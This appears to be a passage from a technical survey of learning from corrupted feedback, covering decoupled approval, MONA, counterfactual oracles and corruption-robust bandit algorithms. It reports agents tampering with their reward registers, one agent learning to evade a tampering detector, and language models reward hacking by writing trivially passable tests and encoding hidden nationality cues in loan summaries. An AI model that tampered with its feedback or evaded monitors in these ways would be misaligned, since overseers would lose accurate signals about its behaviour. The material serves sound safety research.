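Watching a person is of limited help, because each action mainly reveals how the person compares the states it could lead to. The paper gives a counterexample that shows how learning this way can go wrong, and the version below adds rooms and levers.

A robot can go to the kitchen, go to the shower, or wait. If it waits in the shower, a supervisor pulls either the kitchen lever, which may send it to the kitchen, or the shower lever, which makes it more likely to stay. If it waits in the kitchen, it stays there whatever the supervisor does. The robot doesn't know how well the levers work, and it may misperceive them while in the shower.

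| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room the supervisor prefers | Kitchen | Shower |
| Lever the supervisor pulls | Kitchen | Shower |
| Lever the robot sees | Shower | Shower |
| How well that room's lever works | Sends the robot to the kitchen half the time | Keeps the robot in the shower half the time |
| What happens to the robot | Leaves half the time | Leaves half the time |

The robot sees the same thing in both worlds. If it considers misperception less likely than correct perception, it concludes that the supervisor prefers the shower and always goes there. In world 1, this gives it the highest possible regret.

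Researchers had argued informally about whether this kind of agent is vulnerable to corruption. Some thought it was safe because it treats what it sees only as evidence about the true reward, and so gains nothing by corrupting that evidence. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any agent that learns from rewards. The counterexample supports the second group to some extent, since all the evidence about both rooms comes from a single corrupt place. But it needs a much more elaborate setup than a short circuit in a shower, and Everitt and colleagues accept that such agents may be less vulnerable in practice.

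They suggest an agent with several sources of feedback is probably safest. Children, for example, learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgments.

### Errors that follow the state

The conditions fail when an error depends on the state being judged rather than on where the agent receives the judgment. If the supervisor's camera doesn't show the puddle under the table, the robot gets the same false approval in the kitchen, the hallway and the laboratory.

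If one room is faulty, its row in the table of readings is wrong, and comparing it with the other rows exposes the error. But if every room misjudges the puddle in the same way, the puddle's whole column is wrong and nothing in the table contradicts it. The formal model then counts every state as corrupt, because each gives a false reading for the puddle, so no state is safe and a majority vote can't recover the true reward. Stories have the same weakness, since a novel that glorifies revenge reads the same in every room.

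Everitt and colleagues designed the conditions for sensory errors and suggest that an irrational or mistaken supervisor calls for different assumptions. Quantilization can still be used in such cases because it doesn't depend on where the error comes from.

Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected if they had erred independently. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those, which was about 9 percent of the questions on which all nine agreed.

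The majority of the nine was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are worth

n / (1 + 0.39·(n − 1))

independent judges. Nine are worth about 2.2, and no number of them is worth more than 2.6. Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't always mistaken. But the models came from seven different families, and they still shared many errors.

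Checking for contradictions has a similar limit. A model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so a contradiction reveals an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check fails when models share an error that is consistent with their other answers.

### Can anyone be sure that a state is safe?

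A safe state would solve the problem of misjudgments if the evaluations made there were always right. *Learning Normativity* objects that no type of feedback is perfectly trustworthy, because people who label good and bad behavior will get some labels wrong. Averaging many evaluations removes random errors, but not a mistake that an evaluator makes every time.

Physical security may not last either, because a laboratory that is safe for today's robot may not be safe for a more capable one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers isolating or encrypting the process that produces rewards, and predicts that sufficiently capable agents will find ways around most such defenses.

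*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) requires less from its trusted source. Several evaluators rate every step, and each rating is the true reward plus noise and a bias that can depend on the state and action. If the average rating favors the wrong action, any algorithm with sublinear regret in the ratings has linear regret in true rewards. The agent therefore also receives occasional trusted checks, such as whether an action broke a safety rule. After each check, it reduces each evaluator's weight according to how far their rating was from the result.

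The weight of the biased evaluators shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, so the method can work even when most evaluators are biased. Suppose four out of five are biased, and each check lowers their weight relative to the truthful one by about 10 percent. After 50 checks, the four together have less than 3 percent of the total weight. The agent uses the checks to decide whose ratings to trust in other states, so it doesn't need to check every state.

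This works only if at least one evaluator is truthful and truthful evaluators match the checks better than biased ones. If all five overlook the puddle, changing their weights makes no difference. An evaluator that is accurate wherever checks are possible but biased everywhere else keeps its weight.

### When the agent can spread the corruption

To cross-check reward readings, the agent must know where it received them. Otherwise, it can't tell whether 100 readings came from 100 different rooms or all came from the shower. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent is wrong about which state it is in.

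The guarantees also depend on the agent's actions not affecting which states are corrupt. Without this assumption, exploration can be risky, because the agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones. Suppose the short circuit in the shower ruins the robot's sensor for good. One could treat "kitchen with a working sensor" and "kitchen with a ruined sensor" as two separate states, but then half of all states are corrupt and the majority condition can't hold. The theorem also requires that the robot can return to the states where its sensor works, which is impossible here. An agent that knew this in advance would do better to stay out of the shower and ask about it from the kitchen.

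## What changes when the agent asks about an action it did not take?

Once a robot has ruined its own sensor, comparing readings from different rooms no longer helps. Its designers can instead try to remove its incentive to ruin the sensor. An agent tampers when its actions corrupt its own feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that tampers may see a high reward right afterwards, and training then makes tampering more likely.

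Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to break this link. The agent takes one action and learns only from a supervisor's rating of another, drawn independently from the same policy.

### A model in which actions can corrupt feedback

The theory uses the corrupt feedback Markov decision process, which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe together with a platform for experiments. Each step works as follows:

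1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k.
2. The supervisor gives the true feedback δ(s, k).
3. The action leads to a new state s′.
4. The agent observes c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

The corruption depends on the new state, so an action can corrupt the feedback that arrives right after it. The true reward serves only to evaluate the agent, and the designers may train the agent on any feedback, such as ratings or demonstrations.

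Uesato and colleagues use approval, which is a supervisor's rating of how good an action is in the current state, given its long-term consequences. For example, a driving instructor rating "change lanes now" considers the exit a mile ahead. Training can therefore be myopic, meaning that the agent maximizes only its next rating, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

Since no method can cope with every possible corruption, Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption is additive and query-independent:

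observed rating = δ(s, k) + b(s′)

The offset b(s′) can depend on the action taken, through the state it leads to, but not on the query. Given this restriction, the theory does not require safe states or limit the size of the offset or the number of corrupt states.

### Why an equal shift cancels out

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating follows. The table shows the observed ratings.

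| Action taken | Rating if the agent asks about working | Rating if it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary approval training, the agent always asks about the action it has just taken. It therefore sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper.

With decoupled approval, the agent chooses its action independently of the action it asks about. If it tampers with probability p, the rating for either query rises by 10p on average. The average rating is then 1 + 10p for working and 10p for tampering, so working stays ahead by 1 whatever p is and however much tampering adds to ratings.

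A supervisor could also prevent this kind of corruption by rating each proposed action before the agent carries it out. But the agent would then have to wait for the supervisor at every step. With decoupled approval, the agent can act first and receive the rating later.

### The policy-gradient version and its proof

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π to make highly rated actions more likely. The decoupled version repeats these steps:

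1. The agent observes the state s and independently draws an action a and a query k from π.
2. It carries out a and arrives in s′.
3. It receives the rating d = δ(s, k) + b(s′).
4. It adds α·d·∇log π(k|s) to θ.

Here α is the step size and ∇log π(k|s) is the direction that makes k more likely. The only change from ordinary approval training is that k is drawn separately instead of set equal to a.

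Uesato and colleagues prove that the corruption has no effect on the average update. Leaving out α, that average is

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′))·∇log π(k|s)]

The proof has four steps:

1. Split the average into E[δ(s, k)·∇log π(k|s)] and E[b(s′)·∇log π(k|s)].
2. The new state s′ depends on a but not on k, and the agent drew a and k independently. The second part therefore equals E[b(s′)]·E[∇log π(k|s)].
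3. Since ∇log π is ∇π/π, the average of ∇log π(k|s) is the sum of ∇π(k|s) over all actions k. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero.
4. Only the first part remains, and it is the average update that uncorrupted ratings would give.

The second step fails in ordinary approval training. There k equals a, so the offset and the gradient both depend on the same action.

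If the policy in the example has a single parameter z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the average change in z is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two average ratings. This equals 9p(1 − p) in ordinary approval training and −p(1 − p) in decoupled training. At p = 0.5, the changes are +2.25 and −0.25, so the agent learns to tamper more in ordinary training and less in decoupled training.

The proof concerns only the direction of the average update, so it doesn't bound regret. The agent still loses true reward whenever it tampers during training. With a neural network, the agent may also settle on a suboptimal policy, which may happen even with perfect feedback.

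Individual updates can also be very noisy. At p = 0.5, the boost in the example varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 5, while the gap between the two actions is only 1. To measure this gap with a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs about 200 ratings of each action. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would need about 2 million of each. Decoupling in effect turns corruption into noise, which averages out, though sometimes slowly. The agent needs fewer ratings when tampering is rare. At p = 0.01 and a boost of 10, about 8 ratings of each action are enough.

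### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the query independently isn't enough for Q-learning, because its estimates combine ratings from periods when the agent behaved differently.

Suppose the agent in the example spends half its time in a phase where it tampers on 90 percent of steps, and half in one where it tampers on 10 percent. It draws its queries from the same policy, so it also asks about tampering mostly in the first phase, when ratings are inflated.

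| Query | Average rating in the first phase | Average rating in the second phase | Average of all ratings | Average with both phases weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Tamper | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

Working has a higher average rating than tampering in each phase, but tampering has a much higher average overall because 90 percent of its ratings come from the first phase, compared with 10 percent of the ratings for working. The action and the query are independent at any given moment, but they are correlated over the whole run because both depend on the changing policy.

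To correct for this, the agent uses importance sampling, dividing the size of each update by its probability of choosing that query. Answers to rare queries then count for more, and both phases carry equal weight, as in the last column. The policy-gradient method doesn't need this correction because ∇log π already contains a division by π.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the difference between the estimates for any two actions converges to the difference in their true approval. The estimates may stay too high, but the agent ranks the actions correctly. The result covers problems with finitely many states and actions.

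They tested both versions on a problem with the same numbers as the example, running each 100 times from random starting estimates. A run counted as a success if the agent preferred working in more than 80 percent of steps.

| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled, Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
| Decoupled, Q-learning with the correction | 98% |
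| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 0% |
| Decoupled, policy gradient | 95% |

The decoupled policy-gradient agent failed when its starting estimates favored tampering so strongly that it hardly ever tried working. In another test on 1,000 randomly generated decision processes with ten states and four actions, this method earned at least 80 percent of the supervisor's return every time, while ordinary approval training did so 35 percent of the time.

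### When tampering raises only its own rating

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings. For example, an assistant might show its user articles that praise the assistant for choosing such articles. The user then gives a higher rating to that choice, but not to the assistant's other options.

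Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. The average rating for tampering is still 10p, because the 10 is added only if the agent also tampers on that step. But the rating for working is now 1, so tampering gets the higher average rating when p exceeds 0.1.

| Probability of tampering, p | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
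| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | Less tampering |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | Less tampering |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | No change on average |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | More tampering |

In general, the threshold is the gap in true approval divided by the boost, so a boost of 1,000 would lower it to 0.001. Decoupling still helps, since an ordinary agent would compare 10 for tampering with 1 for working at any p, but the outcome now depends on the starting value of p. An agent that starts by choosing at random between the two actions learns to tamper, while one that starts with p at 0.01 learns to work unless noisy updates push p over the threshold. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they haven't proved one.

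Decoupling gives no protection if the articles permanently convince the user. The user's answer to every later question about showing them is then boosted, whatever the assistant does on that step, so the comparison is 10 against 1 again.

Not every violation is this harmful. Suppose tampering makes the rating read 10 for one step, whichever action the agent asks about. The average rating is then 10p + (1 − p) for working and 10p for tampering. Working still has the higher average, but only by 1 − p, so an agent that nearly always tampers gets little evidence that working is better.

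### The REALab experiments

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent can physically interfere with its feedback. Feedback reaches the agent through registers, each made of two movable blocks. The distance between the blocks along one axis represents a number, such as the current reward. Pushing the first block changes the next reading, while pushing the second changes all later ones.

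In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An episode counts as tampering if the number the agent reads ever differs by more than 10 from the number the supervisor wrote.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
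|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards sent directly to the agent | 6% | 14.8 |

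The standard agent went straight to the registers and carried the blocks away, ignoring the apples. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is the rate of accidental tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than that.

Uesato and colleagues trained the tampering detector, a neural network, on examples. When they tested it on a standard agent that wasn't in its training data, it caught every episode with tampering. They then penalized a new agent whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering was above 50 percent. The new agent learned to tamper by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

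Decoupled approval did not require anyone to recognize tampering, but it relied on ratings from an unusually good supervisor, a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. In a real application, nobody would have such a network, because an agent that could learn from true rewards wouldn't need decoupled approval. Each result is an average of only two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, where they differed by 20.

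The environment was also fairly favorable to the method. Kumar and colleagues note that the registers can't represent richer forms of tampering, such as a lasting increase in the ratings of particular actions. They also had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because agents never discovered tampering when the registers were too far away.

On a second task, where the supervisor's ratings discouraged tampering, decoupling made no clear difference. Every approval-based agent, with or without decoupling, tampered in at most 3 percent of episodes, compared with 68 percent for the standard agent.

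### How much of the effect comes from short-sightedness?

On the main task, most of the improvement came before decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, tampering fell from 78 to 26 percent with the change to approval and myopic training, and then to 12 percent with decoupling.

A myopic agent has no reason to prepare to tamper later. The approval agents collected apples as intended until their route took them next to a register, then grabbed or threw a block because that raised the next rating. If all registers had been far from the apples, myopic training might have been enough on its own.

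The example with working and tampering shows when each ingredient matters. The table gives the action that training favors, depending on what tampering increases by 10. In the first column, the agent maximizes its total observed rating over many steps.

| What tampering adds 10 to | Long-term training | Myopic approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating on the next step only | Tamper | Work | Work |
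| The rating on the same step | Tamper | Tamper | Work |
| The rating on the same step, for queries about tampering | Tamper | Tamper | Work if p is below 0.1 |

Decoupling therefore matters most when a single action can have large effects. Uesato and colleagues expect approval in real applications to concern high-level actions, such as an instruction that another program carries out. People can rate these more easily than individual movements, but one instruction could start a long sequence that ends in tampering.

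### MONA: myopic training without decoupling

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the myopic half of this idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent receives feedback on the action it actually took, and maximizes

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from an overseer who sees the point of each step.

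MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for undesired behavior by taking two or more steps that earn it only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues analyze the agent's incentives with a diagram of causes and effects. Training gives the agent an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action through that thing to the quantity it maximizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through all later states and rewards. In MONA, they stop at the reward and approval for the current step.

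They tested MONA in three settings, giving the ordinary and myopic agents the same feedback in each:

- **Programming:** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. MONA scored lower on the agent's own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
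- **Loans:** A language model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did not.
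- **Camera:** On a small grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera then ended the episode. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for the camera task from data that the original team released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

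### What MONA leaves open

In these camera results, the MONA agent received ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced it with approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. The best of these agents never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes and mostly failed at the task. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can't push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat.

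For MONA to work, the approval must reflect whether a plan looks good in advance, not how it turned out. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the result of that decision as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this influenced the copy. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to help its own later steps, but not its incentive to influence another model whose success counted as approval.

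MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. For instance, the programming agent could still write code that lists the expected answers to its tests. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Decoupling would remove part of that incentive, but the agent would still gain from making one particular action look better than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues give no guarantee even against multi-step cheating. An agent might take the first step of a cheat because that step earns a high immediate reward, then reach a state where the second step is also rewarded. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such combinations.

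The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly. If the overseer's approval matches how well an expert would do after each action, MONA earns at least as much observed reward as the expert. But Farquhar and colleagues expect ordinary training to earn more, and they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

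### Judging actions that nobody took

In MONA, the supervisor could look at what an action led to, so the designers have to prevent this. With decoupled approval, the action being rated usually has no outcome to look at, because the agent did something else. This keeps real outcomes out of the rating but makes the rating harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine what the action would have done.

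Some actions the agent did not take are harder to judge than others. Many people could say whether a robot should have gone to the kitchen, even if few could judge whether its elbow motor should have turned two degrees further. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking about goals instead of movements. They also mention having AI systems help the supervisor, though that help may not be trustworthy.

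A good rating must also take the agent's abilities into account. In the REALab experiments, the ratings approximately measured how good an action would be if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. A supervisor who rated ski routes this way would recommend a steep path to a beginner because it is the fastest way down for an expert, even though the beginner would fall. Uesato and colleagues note that ratings should ideally reflect what the agent will actually do next, but its behavior changes as it learns, and people may find such ratings unnatural to give.

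Ratings also take a lot of human time. The decoupled agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with a rating at each one, which would take a person more than three years at one rating per second without a break. Agents trained with other approval-based methods had learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but Uesato and colleagues didn't test decoupling with so little.

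Finally, decoupling protects the supervisor's judgment from tampering but doesn't improve it. If a tampering action looks useful to the supervisor, who rates it 2 and work 1, decoupled training still teaches the agent to tamper.

### Answers that nobody reads

A related design trains a question-answering system only on answers that couldn't have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it a counterfactual oracle. "Oracle" here means the question-answering system, not the source of its feedback.

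The system makes a prediction o of a number F, such as a company's profit. With a small probability, an erasure event occurs and nobody reads the prediction. An automatic process later compares it with the true value and gives a reward such as −(F − o)². Otherwise, people read the prediction, and the system's reward is always zero. The system therefore does best by predicting the average value of F in cases where nobody reads the prediction. It gains nothing from manipulating its readers, provided that it can't manipulate the automatic process.

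Decoupled approval and counterfactual oracles both train on feedback that the behavior being trained can't affect. In decoupled approval, the agent carries out one action and learns from the rating of another. With a counterfactual oracle, people read some answers, and the system learns only from the others, which are erased before anyone reads them. The oracle therefore learns slowly, since at an erasure rate of 1 percent it learns from only one question in a hundred.

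Such a system can be wrong whenever people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the profit became the sum of 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, but if people read that prediction, the company earns 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not for published ones.

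*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasure happens only in the system's internal planning model, so people can read every answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a purely predictive AI similar hypothetical questions and using a second copy to judge whether revealing an answer would do harm.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that such questions describe a world where nobody reads the answer, when in fact people do. The alternative is a prediction that comes true once people have read it. In the company example, that prediction is 10.5, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. But often more than one prediction would come true. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive may reassure them.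 Either forecast would come true, so a system that chooses between them is deciding whether the bank fails.

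## How much regret does a limited amount of corruption cause?

Decoupling reduces what an agent can gain by corrupting its own feedback, but corruption can also come from outside, as when bots commit click fraud. An agent that sees every reward but can't check any of them can still learn if an adversary can alter only a limited amount of feedback. Its regret then depends on that limit, called the corruption budget C.

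### What the budget counts

The budget C of Lykouris and colleagues adds up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, so a change can count toward C even if the agent pulls a different arm. Their refined bound on the regret from each arm depends only on changes to the rewards of that arm and the best arm.

In a Markov decision process, an adversary can alter the rewards and also the transitions, meaning where actions lead. Researchers have measured this corruption in several ways:

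- Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, count corrupted episodes. An episode with one tiny change counts as much as one in which everything is false.
- Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add up the sizes of the changes, with separate totals for rewards and transitions.
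- Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take the largest effect that the changes in an episode could have at any state and action. They scale rewards so that an episode of H steps is worth at most 1 and a single step at most 1/H, and then multiply the effect by H. One completely false reward therefore counts as 1.

All three measures include changes in states that the agent never visits.

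### Does the adversary act before or after the agent?

Suppose an agent tries a certain arm in a random 1 percent of rounds. An adversary who acts before the agent chooses must alter that arm's reward in about 5,000 rounds to falsify 50 trials. An adversary who acts after seeing the choice needs to alter only 50 rewards.

A weak adversary may know the agent's algorithm, its past choices and the probability of each arm, but not which arm the agent is about to draw. A strong adversary knows that too. Choosing arms at random therefore protects the agent from a weak adversary but not from a strong one. If the agent follows a deterministic rule, the two adversaries are equivalent, because the weak one can predict every choice.

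### Why regret of order C is unavoidable

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary makes the better arm show 0, which uses up its whole budget. The two arms look identical during these rounds, so the agent can only guess which is better. It loses about C/2 in reward on average, even if it knows C and exactly what the adversary is doing.

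This argument counts regret in true rewards. If regret is counted in altered rewards, Exp3, a standard algorithm for rewards chosen by an adversary, has regret of order √(KT) with K arms, however large C is. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, explain why the two results are compatible. Suppose the adversary swaps the two arms' rewards in a random half of the first 2C rounds. An agent that guesses earns less than the better arm in the honest rounds. It makes up this loss in the swapped rounds, when that arm shows 0, only if altered rewards count as real.

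Since the two counts differ by at most 2C, Exp3 also has true regret of at most about √(KT) + 2C. Research on corrupted bandits has therefore mostly aimed to improve on this bound by keeping the logarithmic regret of ordinary bandits when there is little or no corruption.

### How bandit algorithms recover from false rewards

In the news site example described earlier, the two headlines attract 70 and 50 percent of visitors. An ordinary elimination algorithm shows each about 345 times and then discards the one that looks worse. If bots erase about 140 of the better headline's clicks during these trials, its observed rate falls to about 30 percent, and the site discards it. Because the site never tries that headline again, it loses about 200,000 clicks over a million visitors, more than a thousand times the number the bots erased.

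If the designers know C, they can widen the margin of error for each arm by C/n, where n is the number of times the agent has pulled it. With C = 140, this adds 0.41 after 345 pulls, so the agent can't yet discard either headline. After 3,500 pulls, it adds 0.04. But the wider margins increase regret even when nobody attacks the site.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running about log₂ T elimination algorithms, called layers, side by side, or about 20 for a million rounds. Layer 8, for example, is used in about 1 of every 256 rounds, chosen at random, so a weak adversary with a budget of 140 alters only about half a reward there on average. Lower-numbered layers learn faster but are more vulnerable to corruption. When a more robust layer discards an arm, all the faster layers must discard it too.

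However, the robust layer takes a long time to rule out a bad arm. It needs to pull the arm about 1/Δ² times, and by then the faster layers may have pulled it about C times as often. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the total is of order C/Δ, multiplied by K and logarithmic factors.

Gupta and colleagues removed the division by Δ with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never discards an arm for good:

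1. The agent divides the run into epochs, each typically about four times as long as the one before.
2. At the end of an epoch, it estimates every arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone.
3. In the next epoch, it pulls each arm about 1/Δ̂² times in random order, where Δ̂ is the estimated gap.

If the adversary spends C in an epoch of N rounds, the estimates shift by about 2C/N at most. Such an error misleads the agent for roughly the next 4N rounds, so it costs on the order of C. New data then correct the mistake. The full bound is of order

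K·C + Σ (log T)²/Δ

where the sum covers all arms except the best. With two arms, a gap of 0.01 and C = 1,000, the corruption term is about 2,000, compared with about 200,000 for the layered algorithm, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The factor K comes from a weakness in BARBAR itself. If the adversary hides the best arm's advantage for a whole epoch, all K arms look equally good, and the agent then spends a very long epoch trying them equally often. Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor if the agent knew any one of C, the smallest gap, or the best arm's mean reward, but they did not solve the general case.

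An agent that is penalized for each query but receives truthful rewards can query at the start and then stop permanently. With corrupted rewards, the agent has to keep trying arms that look bad, because the adversary may have altered the early rewards it observed.

### Why several states make the problem harder

Elimination algorithms for bandits try all the remaining arms about equally often. That approach can take far too long in a task with many steps. If earning a reward requires picking the right one of two actions 20 times in a row, an agent that picks at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Optimistic planning explores much faster, but a few false rewards can mislead it.

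SuperVIsed.C, the algorithm of Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, combines the two methods. It again uses layers that learn from smaller and smaller shares of the episodes. Each layer plans optimistically, but only with actions that the next more robust layer has not ruled out.

The layers could still fail to correct each other, because a robust layer may never visit the states where a fast layer makes mistakes. The agent therefore starts each episode with the fastest layer and, at every step, switches to a more robust one with small probability. This lets the robust layer learn what to do starting from states that the fast layer tends to reach.

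This was the first algorithm with sublinear regret when an adversary can corrupt some transitions as well as rewards. But its regret bound multiplies √T by the amount of corruption, C, so the bound is no longer sublinear once C reaches about √T.

Chen and colleagues made the two terms additive by applying BARBAR to whole policies instead of arms. Even a problem with 25 states and four actions has about 10¹⁵ fixed policies, so the agent can't try each one. It uses the same data to evaluate many policies at once, as in reward-free exploration. If the evaluation takes longer than it could without corruption, the agent concludes that someone has altered the transitions, discards the data and starts again.

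Against a weak adversary, their regret is of order

min(1/Δ, √T) + (1 + Cᵖ)·(Cᵖ + Cʳ)

where Cʳ is the total corruption of rewards and Cᵖ that of transitions. If all transitions are honest, the second term is simply Cʳ. If they are not, it contains the square of Cᵖ.

A strong adversary sees which policy the agent has picked, so random sampling no longer hides the choice. For this case, Chen and colleagues use elimination with very wide margins, which gives regret of order √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)². Even if only the rewards are corrupted, the regret now includes the square of the total corruption. Both algorithms are too slow for practical use because they go through a huge list of policies.

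### The best bound without knowing C

Algorithms that know C in advance already had regret of order √T + C. Wei and colleagues achieved the same without this knowledge by treating each possible budget as a hypothesis to test:

1. The agent runs several copies of a robust algorithm, which assume budgets of about √T, 2√T, 4√T and so on.
2. It picks a copy at random in each episode, and picks copies with larger assumed budgets less often. Each doubling of the budget halves the probability, so every copy has to withstand about the same amount of corruption.
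3. It compares the copies' rewards. If one does much worse than a copy that assumes a larger budget, its own assumption was too low.
4. The agent then drops the smallest assumed budget and starts again with the rest.

A further step improves the bound when one policy is clearly best. The agent notes which policy the copy with the smallest assumed budget uses most often. It then mostly follows that policy, while occasionally testing the alternatives in case the choice was wrong. The final regret is of order

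min(1/Δ, √T) + C

leaving out logarithms and factors for the numbers of states, actions and steps. This bound counts true rewards and holds against a weak adversary.

The first term is the regret from learning without corruption. Δ is the difference in expected reward per episode between the best policy and the second best. If Δ is 0.1, the term is 10. But if two policies differ only in a state that the agent reaches once in 10,000 episodes, Δ is at most 0.0001 and 1/Δ is at least 10,000. Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000, which is smaller than 1/Δ. √T is also smaller if two policies tie for best, because Δ is then defined as zero.

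The second term is the regret that corruption makes unavoidable. The table compares the three bounds for a million episodes when the adversary can alter both rewards and transitions and the gap is too small to improve the bounds. It leaves out the same factors, so the numbers show only how the bounds grow. "Empty" means the bound exceeds 1,000,000, the largest possible regret.

| Algorithm | Bound | C = 0 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
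|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVIsed.C | (1 + C)·√T + C² | 1,000 | 111,000 | Empty | Empty |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 1,000 | 11,000 | Empty | Empty |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Other researchers had already proved an additive regret bound when only the rewards are corrupted. The main advance of Wei and colleagues was to cover corrupted transitions as well.

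They also studied problems with too many states to list, where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. Their practical algorithm for these problems has a corruption term of up to √(C·T), which is 100,000 for C = 10,000. Another of their algorithms has a term of order C, but it takes too much computation to use.

### Recent extensions

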